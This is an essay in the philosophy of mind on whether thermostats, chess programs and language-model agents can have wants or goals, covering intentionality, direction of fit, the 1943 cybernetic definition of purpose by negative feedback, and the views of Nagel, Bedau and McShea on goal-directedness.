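# Can machines and other non-agents want things? Motivation, goal-directedness and intentionality

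## What is being asked when we ask whether a machine wants something

To want or desire a state of affairs (the two words are interchangeable here) is to have an attitude that favours bringing it about. People have such attitudes, and most people would say that dogs do too. The dispute is about things that behave as though they had them. A thermostat, for example, is goal-directed, meaning that it tends to reach or keep a certain state despite disturbances, and a thing can do that without having a mind. It is much less clear that a thermostat has motivation, in the sense of something that moves it to act as desires move people.

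People describe many kinds of things as wanting something, and four cases cover most of the range. A dropped rock falls until something stops it, and people sometimes say it wants to reach the ground. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and switches the heating on or off, and people say it wants the room at 20 degrees. A chess program searches through possible continuations, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score, and its opponent says it wants to win. A language-model agent is a program built around a model trained to predict text. It receives a task in plain words, such as repairing a piece of software, then issues a command, takes in the result and issues the next one, and its user says it wants the tests to pass.

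All these sentences have the same grammar as "Nora wants tea", but so does "the soup wants salt", and nobody thinks the soup has a desire.

The answer matters to explanation because citing a want helps to explain what the machine did only if the want is a real state of the machine. If it is just our way of describing the machine, the mechanism is the whole explanation. The answer also matters to moral status, because a being with desires can have them frustrated, and many people think that frustrating them needs a justification.

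### Intentionality, intention, intensionality

Intentionality is the property of being about, or directed at, something. A belief about dinosaurs, a fear of spiders and a desire for tea all have it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the idea is of the mind as a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Despite how it sounds, the word has no special connection with doing things on purpose.

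An intention is a commitment to do something, and is only one of the many states that have intentionality. In *Intention* (1957), which shaped the modern study of action, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. Michael Thompson gives her example in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998). A man is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water to refill the house's supply. The question "Why?" would not apply if he did not know he was doing these things, or knew only because he had noticed himself doing them. Wanting requires less than intending. A person can want tomorrow to be sunny but cannot intend it, so showing that a thermostat intends nothing does not show that it wants nothing.

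Intensionality, with an *s*, is a feature of words and sentences. The phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to exactly the same animals but differ in meaning. In some sentences, such a difference doesn't affect truth. If Ava kicked Lionel Jospin, and Jospin was the French prime minister, then Ava kicked the French prime minister, whether or not she knew it. In a report of belief, the difference can matter. Hesperus and Phosphorus are two names for one planet, but Ava may believe that Hesperus is shining and not believe that Phosphorus is, because she thinks the names belong to different planets. A sentence is intensional when swapping names for the same thing can turn it from true to false. Reports of beliefs and desires are often intensional, which is one reason people confuse intensionality with intentionality, but intentionality is a feature of Ava's belief,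 while intensionality is a feature of the sentence that reports it.

### Brentano's claim

Franz Brentano brought intentionality, or aboutness, into modern philosophy in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He wrote that every mental phenomenon has an object: to love is to love something, and to desire is to desire something. He went further and claimed that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it." Philosophers summarize both claims by calling intentionality the mark of the mental, meaning that all mental states have it and nothing else does.

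Brentano also saw that this directedness is a peculiar sort of relation, if it is one at all. Cleopatra cannot kiss Caesar unless he exists, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. In a 1911 appendix, Brentano wrote that only the thinker has to be real, and he suggested calling mental reference "quasi-relational". According to PhilPapers' *Brentano*, scholars disagree about whether he had changed his view since 1874. Desires are mostly directed at what is not yet the case. Similarly, if a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 is directed at anything, it is directed at a warmer room that does not exist.

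The "nothing else does" half of the thesis is the half that bears on machines, and people can reason from it in opposite directions. Someone who thinks a thermostat is merely physical can infer from Brentano that none of its states is about the temperature, and therefore that it wants nothing. Someone convinced that its states are about the temperature must conclude either that the thermostat has some scrap of a mind or that Brentano was wrong. The thesis alone does not settle which of them is right about the thermostat.

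### How wants explain actions

Philosophers class beliefs and desires as propositional attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives their general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude, and P is the proposition stated in the "that" clause. Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life; someone else might fear or doubt the same proposition. Sentences with "want" usually leave out the "that" clause, but it is easy to supply. In "The thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees", the subject is the thermostat, the attitude is wanting, and the proposition is that the room is at 20 degrees. Such an ascription can therefore be wrong either because the subject has no state with that content, or because it has one but does not *want* what the content describes.

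Attitudes such as beliefs and desires are useful because they explain what people do. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella on her way out because she wants to stay dry, believes it is going to rain, and believes an umbrella will keep the rain off. Each of these attitudes is needed to explain what she did. She would leave the umbrella at home if she liked getting wet, however sure she was of the rain. She would also leave it if she thought it was torn, though she might take a hat instead. Philosophers who define attitudes by their causes and effects hold, roughly, that when a person believes an action would bring about a result, and desires that result with no stronger desire against it, the belief and desire typically cause an intention to perform the action.

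The example shows that no piece of behaviour can be matched to a single attitude on its own, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Roderick Chisholm's work of 1957. The woman with the umbrella might want to return it to a friend and have no view about the weather. An observer who credits her with a desire always assumes some beliefs as well, and so does anyone who infers a desire from a chess program's moves. Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", but nobody can tell what a thing is trying to get without some idea of what it takes its situation to be.

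In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) explained a thermostat's behavior in terms of beliefs and a goal. His thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, when the thermostat believes that the room is too cold, it signals the furnace. It has no other beliefs, such as an opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo. McCarthy said he was being provocative, but his account does have the structure of a belief-desire explanation.

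### Direction of fit

Two of those states can concern the temperature of the same room, yet one is a belief and the other a goal. The usual explanation of the difference comes from Anscombe's story of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up containing the same words. But if the detective has written "butter" and the basket holds margarine, he corrects his list. If "butter" is on the shopper's list and he has picked up margarine, he has to change what is in the basket, because crossing out the word would not fix his mistake.

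Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs, like the detective's list, ought to match the world, and a person whose belief is false has made a mistake. Desires are like the shopper's list because they are satisfied when the world comes to match them, and an unfulfilled desire is not a mistake in the same way.

A thermostat seems to contain one list of each sort. When the room is at 17 degrees and the setting is 20, the furnace warms the room, and nobody expects the setting to drop to 17. If the sensor reads 22 when the room is at 17, the sensor is wrong. McCarthy allowed for a similar description, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be.

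How much this settles depends on whether direction of fit concerns what *does* change or what *ought to* change when the two sides don't match. A thermostat passes easily if it only has to change the room rather than the setting. But the word "mistake" in Anscombe's story implies a standard by which one side is wrong, and it is an open question whether a thermostat has such a standard or its owner supplies it. Anscombe also remarked that the list stands in the same relation to the shopping whether the man wrote it himself or his wife gave it to him as an order, and a thermostat's setting is like the wife's list because somebody else chose it.

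### Does the thermostat want the room at 20 degrees?

People can agree about every wire in the thermostat and still give five different answers.

To say that a machine wants something may be to make a literal claim about a state inside it. This is realism about attitudes, the view that a system can have a desire whether or not anyone interprets it as having one. The most common realist view of belief is that a believer has a representation in its head with the right content and the right role, and most contemporary philosophers of mind largely accept this view. A realist about desire can look for a representation with a different role, which is to bring about action. A realist can also deny that a thermostat meets the requirements for having desires. Fred Dretske, who held a realist view of this kind about belief, considered marine bacteria whose internal magnets steer them down towards water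 poor in oxygen, where they thrive. The magnets have the function of indicating a direction, so on his account they represent something. He still denied that the bacteria have full beliefs, because they lack an integrated set of such systems built up partly by learning, though he regarded the exact boundary as a matter of terminology.

Interpretivists, among them Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that the sentence "the machine wants something" can be true because interpreting the machine that way works. On their view, having a desire consists in being a system to which the best interpretation attributes that desire, and no further fact inside the system settles whether it has the desire. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would then have beliefs. Wants on this view are real in roughly the way that the equator is real. It is true that the Congo lies on the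 equator, even though no line is marked on the ground.

A fictionalist would say that the thermostat has no desires and that talk of them is a useful fiction. For example, when the upstairs of McCarthy's house was too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve. These questions were useful for finding the fault, and they would have been just as useful to someone who thinks that thermostats believe nothing.

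Others will say that the sentence is false, sometimes for different reasons. Most of them think that people have desires and thermostats do not. Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland think that the everyday theory of beliefs and desires is a bad theory that will be abandoned, as the theory of phlogiston was. If they are right, the sentence about the thermostat is false, and the one about Nora and her tea is also false, strictly speaking.

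The last possibility is that the sentence is meaningless. McCarthy recalled that behaviourists and positivists had dismissed the older psychology's talk of will and intellect as meaningless. Positivists held, roughly, that a statement about the world has no content if no observation could count for or against it. On such a view, "the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees" would be neither true nor false, unless it were shorthand for a statement about switches and temperatures.

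### Making sense and being true

A claim cannot be both false and meaningless, but people arguing about machines often use "that's nonsense" as a more emphatic way of saying "that's false". If a sentence has no meaning, neither does its denial, so a person who insists that thermostats do *not* want anything has already granted that the claim makes sense. Chemists could find out that "Burning wood gives off phlogiston" is false only because they understood what it would take for it to be true. It is at least as common to make the reverse mistake of concluding that a machine has wants because talk of its wants is intelligible, or even because such talk leads to correct predictions.

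Usefulness is distinct from both. McCarthy thought that ascribing beliefs to a simple thermostat was legitimate, though unnecessary for anyone studying thermostats. For bigger programs, he gave practical reasons to ascribe beliefs and goals even when the complete program listing is available: the program's state at a given moment is usually hard to observe, and a simulation of the program and its surroundings may run a billion times too slowly. He called these reasons epistemological, meaning that they come from limits on what people can find out. A realist, an interpretivist and a fictionalist can all accept these reasons, so they don't decide between those views.

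McCarthy wrote that ascribing a want to a machine is legitimate when it "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person". Saying that a person wants something conveys a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, whose desire for tea typically leads her to make some, to feel an urge for it when she has none, to find the thought of it pleasant, to keep returning to that thought and to judge that tea seems a good idea. A thermostat has a counterpart to the first of these but apparently not to the others. Theorists disagree about which of these are essential to desire, so two people could apply McCarthy's test to the same thermostat, with the same facts, and reach opposite verdicts.

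## Negative feedback as a definition of purpose

Nora makes tea when she has none, and a thermostat turns on the heating when the room is cold. Both act to close a gap between how things are and some other state. Engineers call the machine's version negative feedback, meaning control in which the measured gap between the actual and target states drives a change that reduces the gap. In the 1940s a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer proposed defining purposeful behaviour, in both machines and animals, as behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

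### A thermostat and a timer

When it is 5 °C outside, a thermostat set to 20 °C switches the heater on when its sensor reads below 19.5 °C and off when it reads above 20.5 °C. In between, it leaves the heater as it is, so at 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on which threshold the temperature crossed last. If the thresholds were the same, the heater would keep flicking on and off.

Suppose the room loses heat in proportion to the difference between the inside and outside temperatures, which cools it by 1.5 degrees an hour when it is at 20 degrees, and that the heater would warm it by 4.5 degrees an hour if no heat were lost. With the heater off, the room takes 40 minutes to cool from 20.5 degrees to 19.5. The heater then comes on and warms the room by about 3 degrees an hour after losses, so the room returns to 20.5 in 20 minutes. The heater runs for 20 minutes in every hour,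 and the average temperature is 20.

Now someone opens a window, and the room loses heat twice as fast. It cools from 20.5 to 19.5 in 20 minutes and takes 40 minutes to warm up again. The heater runs for twice as long as before, and the average temperature is still 20. The thermostat has no part that detects windows. Cold air reaches the sensor, the sensor switches on the heater, and the heater warms the air around the sensor until the sensor switches the heater off.

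An identical heater in another room runs on a timer, which turns it on for 20 minutes and then off for 40. With the window shut, the temperature in this room rises and falls exactly as it does in the room with the thermostat. With the window open, the heater still supplies the same heat, so the room cools towards 12.5 degrees, the temperature at which that heat now balances the losses.

| | Thermostat | Timer |
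|---|---|---|
| Window shut: heating per hour | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Window shut: average temperature | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Window open: heating per hour | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Window open: average temperature in the end | 20 °C | 12.5 °C |

To find out which device is in the room, an observer has to disturb the room and see what happens, because a week of readings taken with the window shut would not be enough to distinguish the devices. One disturbance may not be enough either. Somebody who knew that the window would be open from eight to nine every morning could program a timer to allow for it, though the timer would fail on the first day the window opened at ten.

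The thermostat can also fail, because it can keep the room at 20 degrees only against disturbances that its heater is strong enough to offset. If someone also opens the front door and the heat losses double again, the heater will run without a break and the room will still cool to a little over 16 degrees.

*The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback control, explains the same loop with the float in a lavatory cistern. When the water is low, the float drops and opens a valve. The incoming water lifts the float, which closes the valve, so opening the valve indirectly causes it to close. Positive feedback drives a system to an extreme and cannot hold it steady. For example, when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, the sound feeds back and adds to itself until it howls. Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria, used negative feedback to steady the flow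 of a water clock in the third century BC, and James Watt used it in 1788 to steady the speed of a steam engine.

### The 1943 classification

The idea that such devices might explain purpose came out of war work. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a system for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where an aeroplane would be when a shell reached it. The system was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the distance between a current state and an intended one. He and Bigelow then wrote a paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth that became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

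In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) first defined behaviour entirely from the outside. An object's output is any change it produces in its surroundings, its input is any outside event that modifies it, and its behaviour is any change in it relative to its surroundings. They left what the object is made of and how its parts work together to a different kind of study. They then divided behaviour into smaller and smaller classes.

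They first classified behaviour by where its energy comes from. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy in its output, and passive otherwise. A thrown ball is passive, and presumably so is a dropped rock. A soaring bird is passive too, because the energy it controls stays outside it. The thermostat counts as active only if "the object" includes the heater, because the box on the wall only throws a switch. The paper allowed for purposeful behaviour only within the active class, so, oddly, a buzzard circling on rising air while it looks for rabbits could not count as purposeful until it flapped its wings.

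They defined active behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and purposeless if not. A goal, in their sense, was a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with another object or event. They rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel so that it will not favour any result. A clock has a purpose for its maker and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. A gun serves the purposes of whoever fires it, but it will fire just as well at random. But they called machines such as a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful", because reaching the target is part of how the machine itself works.

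Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow divided purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback. In feedback behaviour, which they also called teleological, the object's current distance from the goal controls what it does. In non-feedback behaviour, no signal from the goal alters the behaviour once it is under way. A snake's strike at a frog belongs to the second class, because it is probably too fast for anything the snake sees during the strike to reach its muscles in time. Strictly speaking, then, negative feedback defines only the teleological part of purposeful behaviour, but they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it. They reconciled these statements by saying that signals from the goal are necessary at *some* time. This works for the snake, which saw the frog before it struck. It works less well for their other example, a machine that somebody has set to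 hit a luminous object although the machine cannot detect light. The only signals from that goal went to the person who set the machine, and it is hard to see why the machine should count as purposeful if a gun does not.

Rosenblueth and colleagues further divided feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, without prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be, which they called first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because it can learn from smell how far away the source is but little about where the source is heading. A thermostat is also non-predictive, since it does not respond to a cold front until the room has cooled.

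The scheme could also suggest hypotheses about animals. When a machine steers by feedback and overcorrects, it overshoots the target, turns back too hard, overshoots further on the other side, and finally misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. These patients seem normal at rest, but when they carry a glass of water to their mouths, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. This is some reason to think the comparison between machines and animals was more than a figure of speech, at least for the control of movement.

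Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow also hoped to make purpose respectable again. They thought scientists had given up on teleology chiefly because it seemed to need a cause that comes later than its effect, as if the room being warm at noon caused the heater to come on at eleven. Feedback needs no such cause. The heater comes on at eleven because the sensor registers that the room is too cold at that time.

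### "May be interpreted"

The founding definition counts behaviour as purposeful if it *may be interpreted* as directed to a goal, which leaves open whether an observer finds purpose in a machine or reads it in. A realist could take the definition to mean that the behaviour is good evidence of a goal, while an interpretivist could take it to mean that having a goal consists in being open to that interpretation.

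Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that the words were vague, but argued that people know purpose from their own voluntary actions, where it is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact". A man who decides to drink from a glass selects a purpose, and the movements follow without his ordering particular muscles to contract by particular amounts. They thought that stimulating the motor regions of the brain does not reproduce a voluntary action because it sets off the output pathways without setting off a purpose.

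This is a realist argument, and it fits poorly with the method the paper had just announced. That method looks only at inputs and outputs, while the argument relies on what it is like to decide to drink and on what happens inside a brain. The argument may well show that purposes are real in people, but not that a torpedo has them, because all the evidence about the torpedo comes from its outward behaviour. They concluded that the definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but that the concept was worth keeping because it was useful. Like McCarthy's practical reasons for ascribing beliefs to programs, this usefulness leaves open whether the machine really has a purpose.

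### The exchange of 1950

Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) made these ideas widely known. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) examined the underlying definitions and found them so loose that almost anything could meet them. If behaviour is any change in a thing with respect to its surroundings, a perfectly still object is behaving whenever the things around it move. The definition of a goal also relied on a "correlation" that was never explained. Taylor took the word in its ordinary sense, as some mutual relationship between two things.

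But everything ends up in some relationship to something. A clockwork car that crosses the floor and runs down beside a table leg has supplied its own energy and reached a definite position with respect to the leg, so the definition's wording allows an observer to call the leg its goal.

Requiring feedback excludes the clockwork car, which would not return to its course if a child nudged it. But an observer cannot say that an object's error controls its behaviour without knowing what counts as an error, and therefore what the goal is. Taylor thought it difficult to identify the goal of any inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. He also described negative feedback without mentioning a goal, as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing.

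This objection is weaker against the thermostat than against the clockwork car. Someone who had never met the owner and didn't know what heating was for could open windows, light fires, and record that the temperature kept returning to about 20, all without referring to human purposes. It is less clear that the experiment would reveal a single goal, because the results would fit equally well with keeping the room at 20, keeping it between 19.5 and 20.5, or keeping the heater off whenever the room is above 20.5 and on whenever it is below 19.5.

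Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the original paper, yet had not said what he himself took purpose to be. They gave the example of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if the car had mechanical sense organs and controls instead of a human driver.

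Either car turns when the man on the road turns, but this is better evidence that the two cars are equally dangerous than that they have the same kind of purpose. If people attribute purposes to one another because of behaviour like this, it would be arbitrary to deny them to a machine that behaves in the same way. However, a driver who means only to frighten the man may follow him just as closely as one who means to kill him, and brake at the last moment. Until then, the two drivers' cars behave identically, although the drivers have different purposes. A defender of the 1943 definition can reasonably answer that the difference would show up in the braking, or in what the drivers would do if the man fell over, but this answer depends on behaviour that may never happen.

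Taylor's rejoinder, which appeared alongside the reply, raised a different objection. Even if observers must infer other people's purposes from what they do, an agent need not observe his own behaviour to find out what his purpose is. The driver knows before the car moves that he is trying to run the man down. Anscombe's man at the pump, likewise, does not learn what he is doing by watching his arm. The objection is awkward for Rosenblueth and Wiener because the 1943 paper started from people's awareness of their own voluntary acts. It counts against the claim that purpose *is* a pattern of outward behaviour, because an agent can know the purpose without observing the pattern. It does not prove that machines lack purposes, since a machine might have a purpose without knowing it, as animals perhaps do.

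Taylor accepted the complaint that he had offered no view of his own, and proposed one based on belief and desire in a broad sense. In that sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. If purpose depends on desire, it cannot be used to explain desire, and we cannot tell whether a thermostat has purposes until we know whether it can want things.

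Part of the dispute was about words. Taylor pointed out that Stevenson Smith had described many examples of such regulation in 1914 without mentioning purpose, calling them auto-adjustment. Commenting on the exchange in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Moulyn (1951) suggested that the discussion had overlooked the psychological side of the problem. In *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, Wimsatt (1970) observed that the critics had mostly attacked the original paper's behaviourism and its use of the word "teleological". He thought both sides had largely taken the concept of feedback for granted.

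### Perry's thermostat

The thesis was also older than Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow seem to have realized. Taylor cited the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry's 1917 paper *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, which had examined a nearly identical thesis, with the examples of the thermostat and the steam-engine governor.

Perry distinguished things that return to a state from things that act to maintain it. A candle flame bent by a gust of wind straightens when the gust has passed, but it does nothing to counteract the wind. A thermostat restores the temperature while the window is still open. Perry wrote this second pattern as E + R = C, where E is the action of the environment, R is the response and C is a constant result. In the room described above, the open window takes away an extra 1.5 degrees an hour and the longer heating puts 1.5 degrees back, so the sum is zero. He also thought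 it did not matter that people had designed the thermostat, since a similar mechanism might have arisen in nature.

Even so, Perry denied that the thermostat responds *because of* the result. Once the rule is fixed, the response follows from the stimulus alone. Suppose an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake. At 19.5 degrees it will switch on the cooling, the room will get colder, and the cooling will stay on. So warming the room was never the reason the thermostat switched anything on. Perry held that a response occurs for the sake of a result only if it occurs when it would have that result and doesn't occur when it wouldn't. He granted that it would not be nonsense to call the set temperature good and the open window bad, but he preferred to keep such words for behaviour that is "plastic or modifiable".

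A chess program comes closer to Perry's standard. It plays a move because its search shows that the move leads to a better position, and it would play a different move if the search had a different result. It is harder to classify under the 1943 scheme. It responds to the opponent's moves and looks ahead as the cat does, but its scores estimate how good a position is, and it has no measure of its distance from checkmate.

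A language-model agent that repairs software fits the feedback pattern more easily. It runs the tests, reads the failures, changes the code and runs the tests again. The failures are the measured error, and the agent stops when none remain. If it can't run the tests until it has finished, it is more like the snake in mid-strike, because it gets no feedback from them while it works.

### Why 20 degrees, and for whom

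The definition identifies an observable difference between a thermostat and a timer. Opening a window on a cold day shows that the thermostat corrects for the lost heat and the timer does not. But pendulums and marbles in bowls also return to one place, and we need to look more closely at what correcting involves to tell whether this difference separates thermostats from them.

But negative feedback does not explain why the thermostat should keep the room at 20. If the owner turns the dial to 12, it will keep the room at 12 in exactly the same way, because nothing in the mechanism favours one target over another. When Nora's doctor tells her to give up tea, she may decide that she would rather go on drinking it, but a thermostat has no comparable way to reject a new setting.

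Feedback also doesn't settle whose goal the warm room is. The psychologist William Powers, who thought his colleagues had misunderstood cybernetics, argued that a machine's output looks like the thing under control only in relation to its user's purposes. In his view, living systems control their own inputs. The distinction also applies to the thermostat. If a lamp beside the sensor keeps it at 22 degrees, the heater will stay off while the rest of the room cools towards the 5 degrees outside. The feedback loop is working as before, and the gap it responds to has closed, but the person who wanted a warm room is cold.

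## What separates a goal-directed system from a falling rock

People once thought, as a matter of physics, that a rock has a goal. Aristotle held that a rock seeks the ground by nature, and he used the same principle to explain why acorns grow into oaks (McShea and Babcock, 2024, *Elusive but everywhere*). On this view, heavy things have a natural place below, smoke has one above, and each moves towards its place unless something blocks it.

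Newton's law of gravity, published in 1687, explains why a rock falls without assuming that the rock has a destination. The Earth and the rock attract each other with a force F = GMm/r², where M and m are their masses, r is the distance between their centres and G is a constant. The same law applies to a rock on its way up and to the Moon, which the Earth has pulled on for billions of years without the two colliding. Whether an object lands depends on where it started and how fast it was moving.

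In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher Ernest Nagel observed that people stopped classing some systems as goal-directed as physics improved. He thought it an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis. Suppes (2012) quotes this passage in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*. Nagel also pointed out that physicists can state ordinary mechanics in the language of goals, by treating a body's path as the one that minimises or maximises some quantity. So a rock can't have a goal merely because physicists can describe its fall this way.

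### The marble in the bowl

A falling rock corrects for very little. A gust of wind changes where it lands, and a ledge can stop it for good. A marble in a bowl is a harder case because it returns to the bottom when disturbed. Released anywhere on the side, it rolls back and forth until friction brings it to rest at the bottom, and if someone flicks it, it ends up there again. An observer might test whether a room has a thermostat by opening a window and checking whether the temperature recovers. If the observer applied the same test to the marble, they would have to conclude that it was aiming for the bottom.

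In the 1940s and 1950s E. S. Russell, Gerd Sommerhoff and Richard Braithwaite tried to describe goal-directed behaviour from the outside, and Nagel later built on their work. They relied on two features, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby (2024) defines in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for internal or external disturbances, within a certain range, to stay on course. A hunting falcon is plastic because it can reach its prey from any part of a field, and persistent because it turns when the prey does.

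Nagel made the idea more exact, as Tugby's book *Teleology* (2024) explains. Suppose a system is in a goal state G, and several of its parts affect whether it stays there. A primary variation is a change in the state of one of these parts that would take the system out of G if the others stayed as they were. The system is goal-directed towards G if, when a primary variation occurs, the other parts change in a way that keeps it in G or brings it back. On this account, goal-directedness comes in degrees, because some systems can make up for a wider range of changes than others. The thermostat described earlier could keep the room at 20 degrees if the heat losses doubled, but not if they quadrupled.

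Nagel's favourite example was the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys adjust how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles adjust how fast they release water into it. Few people would object to calling this goal-directed, but the marble meets the same definition. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem. Nagel admitted that persistence and plasticity occur in nearly every process that restores an equilibrium, and he thought a concept covering all such processes would be superfluous because it would distinguish nothing.

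Bedau gives good reasons not to solve this problem by saying that a system has a goal only if people care where it ends up. There are probably living things that nobody will ever discover, and they still pursue their goals. And the marble does not acquire a goal just because somebody badly wants it to return to the bottom, perhaps to win a bet.

### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel's own solution was to add the condition that the relevant variables in a goal-directed system must be independent of each other. Within certain limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. In particular, the disturbance must not determine the response by a law of nature.

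In a round bowl, the force that pushes the marble back towards the bottom is mgx/R, where mg is the marble's weight, x is its horizontal distance from the bottom and R is the radius of the curve that its centre follows. If R is 10 centimetres, the force on a marble 2 centimetres out is always a fifth of its weight, and nobody can change that force while keeping the marble there. If you cut the wire between a thermostat and its heater, however, the room can be at 15 degrees or 25 with the heater on or off, because no law of nature ties the room's temperature to whether the heater is on. Nagel made the same point with Watt's governor. If you disconnect it from the steam engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the governor's arms.

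Andrew Woodfield pointed out that the temperature and the heater are not independent in a working thermostat, because a wire connects them. Nagel replied that the independence condition should ignore any connection that the system itself creates. Without the wiring, the temperature and the heater would vary separately.

But this reply makes the verdict depend on how we describe the system, because it treats the wire as a part that could have been missing and the shape of the bowl as fixed. Bedau imagines smashing the bowl. A marble on a flat table among the pieces can be 2 centimetres from where the bottom used to be with no force pushing it towards that point, so displacement and restoring force are independent apart from the connection that the bowl created. If cutting the wire is a fair test of the thermostat, breaking the bowl seems a fair test of the marble. The independence condition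 also depends on which laws of nature people know about, and according to Suppes, Nagel accepted this as an honest admission of the state of science.

A better test would not break either device. A lamp beside the thermostat's sensor, as in the earlier example, separates the heater's response from the room's temperature while every part still works. The thermostat has a setting, a reading and a response, and a person can interfere with any one of them without changing the others. In the bowl, a single shape serves as all three, so they can't be changed separately. Denting the side of the bowl so that the marble comes to rest there is not equivalent to using the lamp, because the dent changes where the marble can rest, while the lamp leaves the thermostat's setting unchanged.

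This concerns which parts the device has and how they affect one another, not just how we describe it. Some defenders of Nagel's approach have said something similar. *Teleology* reports Justin Garson's remark that a ball is the same all the way through, whereas a typical goal-directed system has distinct parts that contribute to the result in different ways. Tugby suggests that negative feedback may be one way a system meets Nagel's independence condition.

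Bedau thinks that accounts based on internal feedback face the same kind of trouble as Nagel's. His examples are increasingly elaborate pendulums. One hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature, so two independent variables govern it. Another has a steel bob and a magnet underneath, which gives it two independent restoring forces. The last hangs from a balloon and swings above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, while the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the length of its rubber band. These pendulums have no goals, and Bedau is right that complexity alone will never give a pendulum one. But none of them has a part that registers how far the bob has swung and adjusts the force accordingly, so they are not evidence against an account that requires such a part.

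Bedau himself thinks the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom benefits nobody. If the marble and bowl were an organ of balance inside an animal, they would be part of a goal-directed system, although the marble would roll exactly as before. The same is true if a person uses them to check whether a table is steady. This explains why we readily call a thermostat goal-directed, since it keeps its owner warm. But a thermostat still corrects for an open window when nobody is home to benefit, and Bedau allows in a note that it may be enough for somebody to have believed or intended that the device would be useful. That would make a machine's goal depend on what people think of it. This may be correct, but then it is hard to see how the machine could want anything of its own.

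### Direction by a field

Nagel and Bedau both thought the marble lacked something, but the biologist Daniel McShea looks outside the goal-directed thing. His online essay *Teleology* proposes that every goal-directed system consists of a smaller entity that moves within a larger field and takes its direction from it. A homing torpedo, for example, moves through the sound that spreads from its target ship. It can find the ship from many starting points and recover from a wrong turn because the sound is present in all those places. On this account, plasticity and persistence both come from the size of the field.

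The entity also needs some freedom to stray, because otherwise it would have nothing to recover from. McShea illustrates direction from above with a helium balloon. If someone moves the balloon three centimetres to the left, each atom inside it moves the same distance on average, although at any moment a given atom may be flying to the right. He does not want to call the atom goal-directed, so being inside a larger thing that directs it is not sufficient. He says goal-directedness also takes a "delicate balance" between direction and freedom, but this criterion is hard to apply without knowing how to measure that balance.

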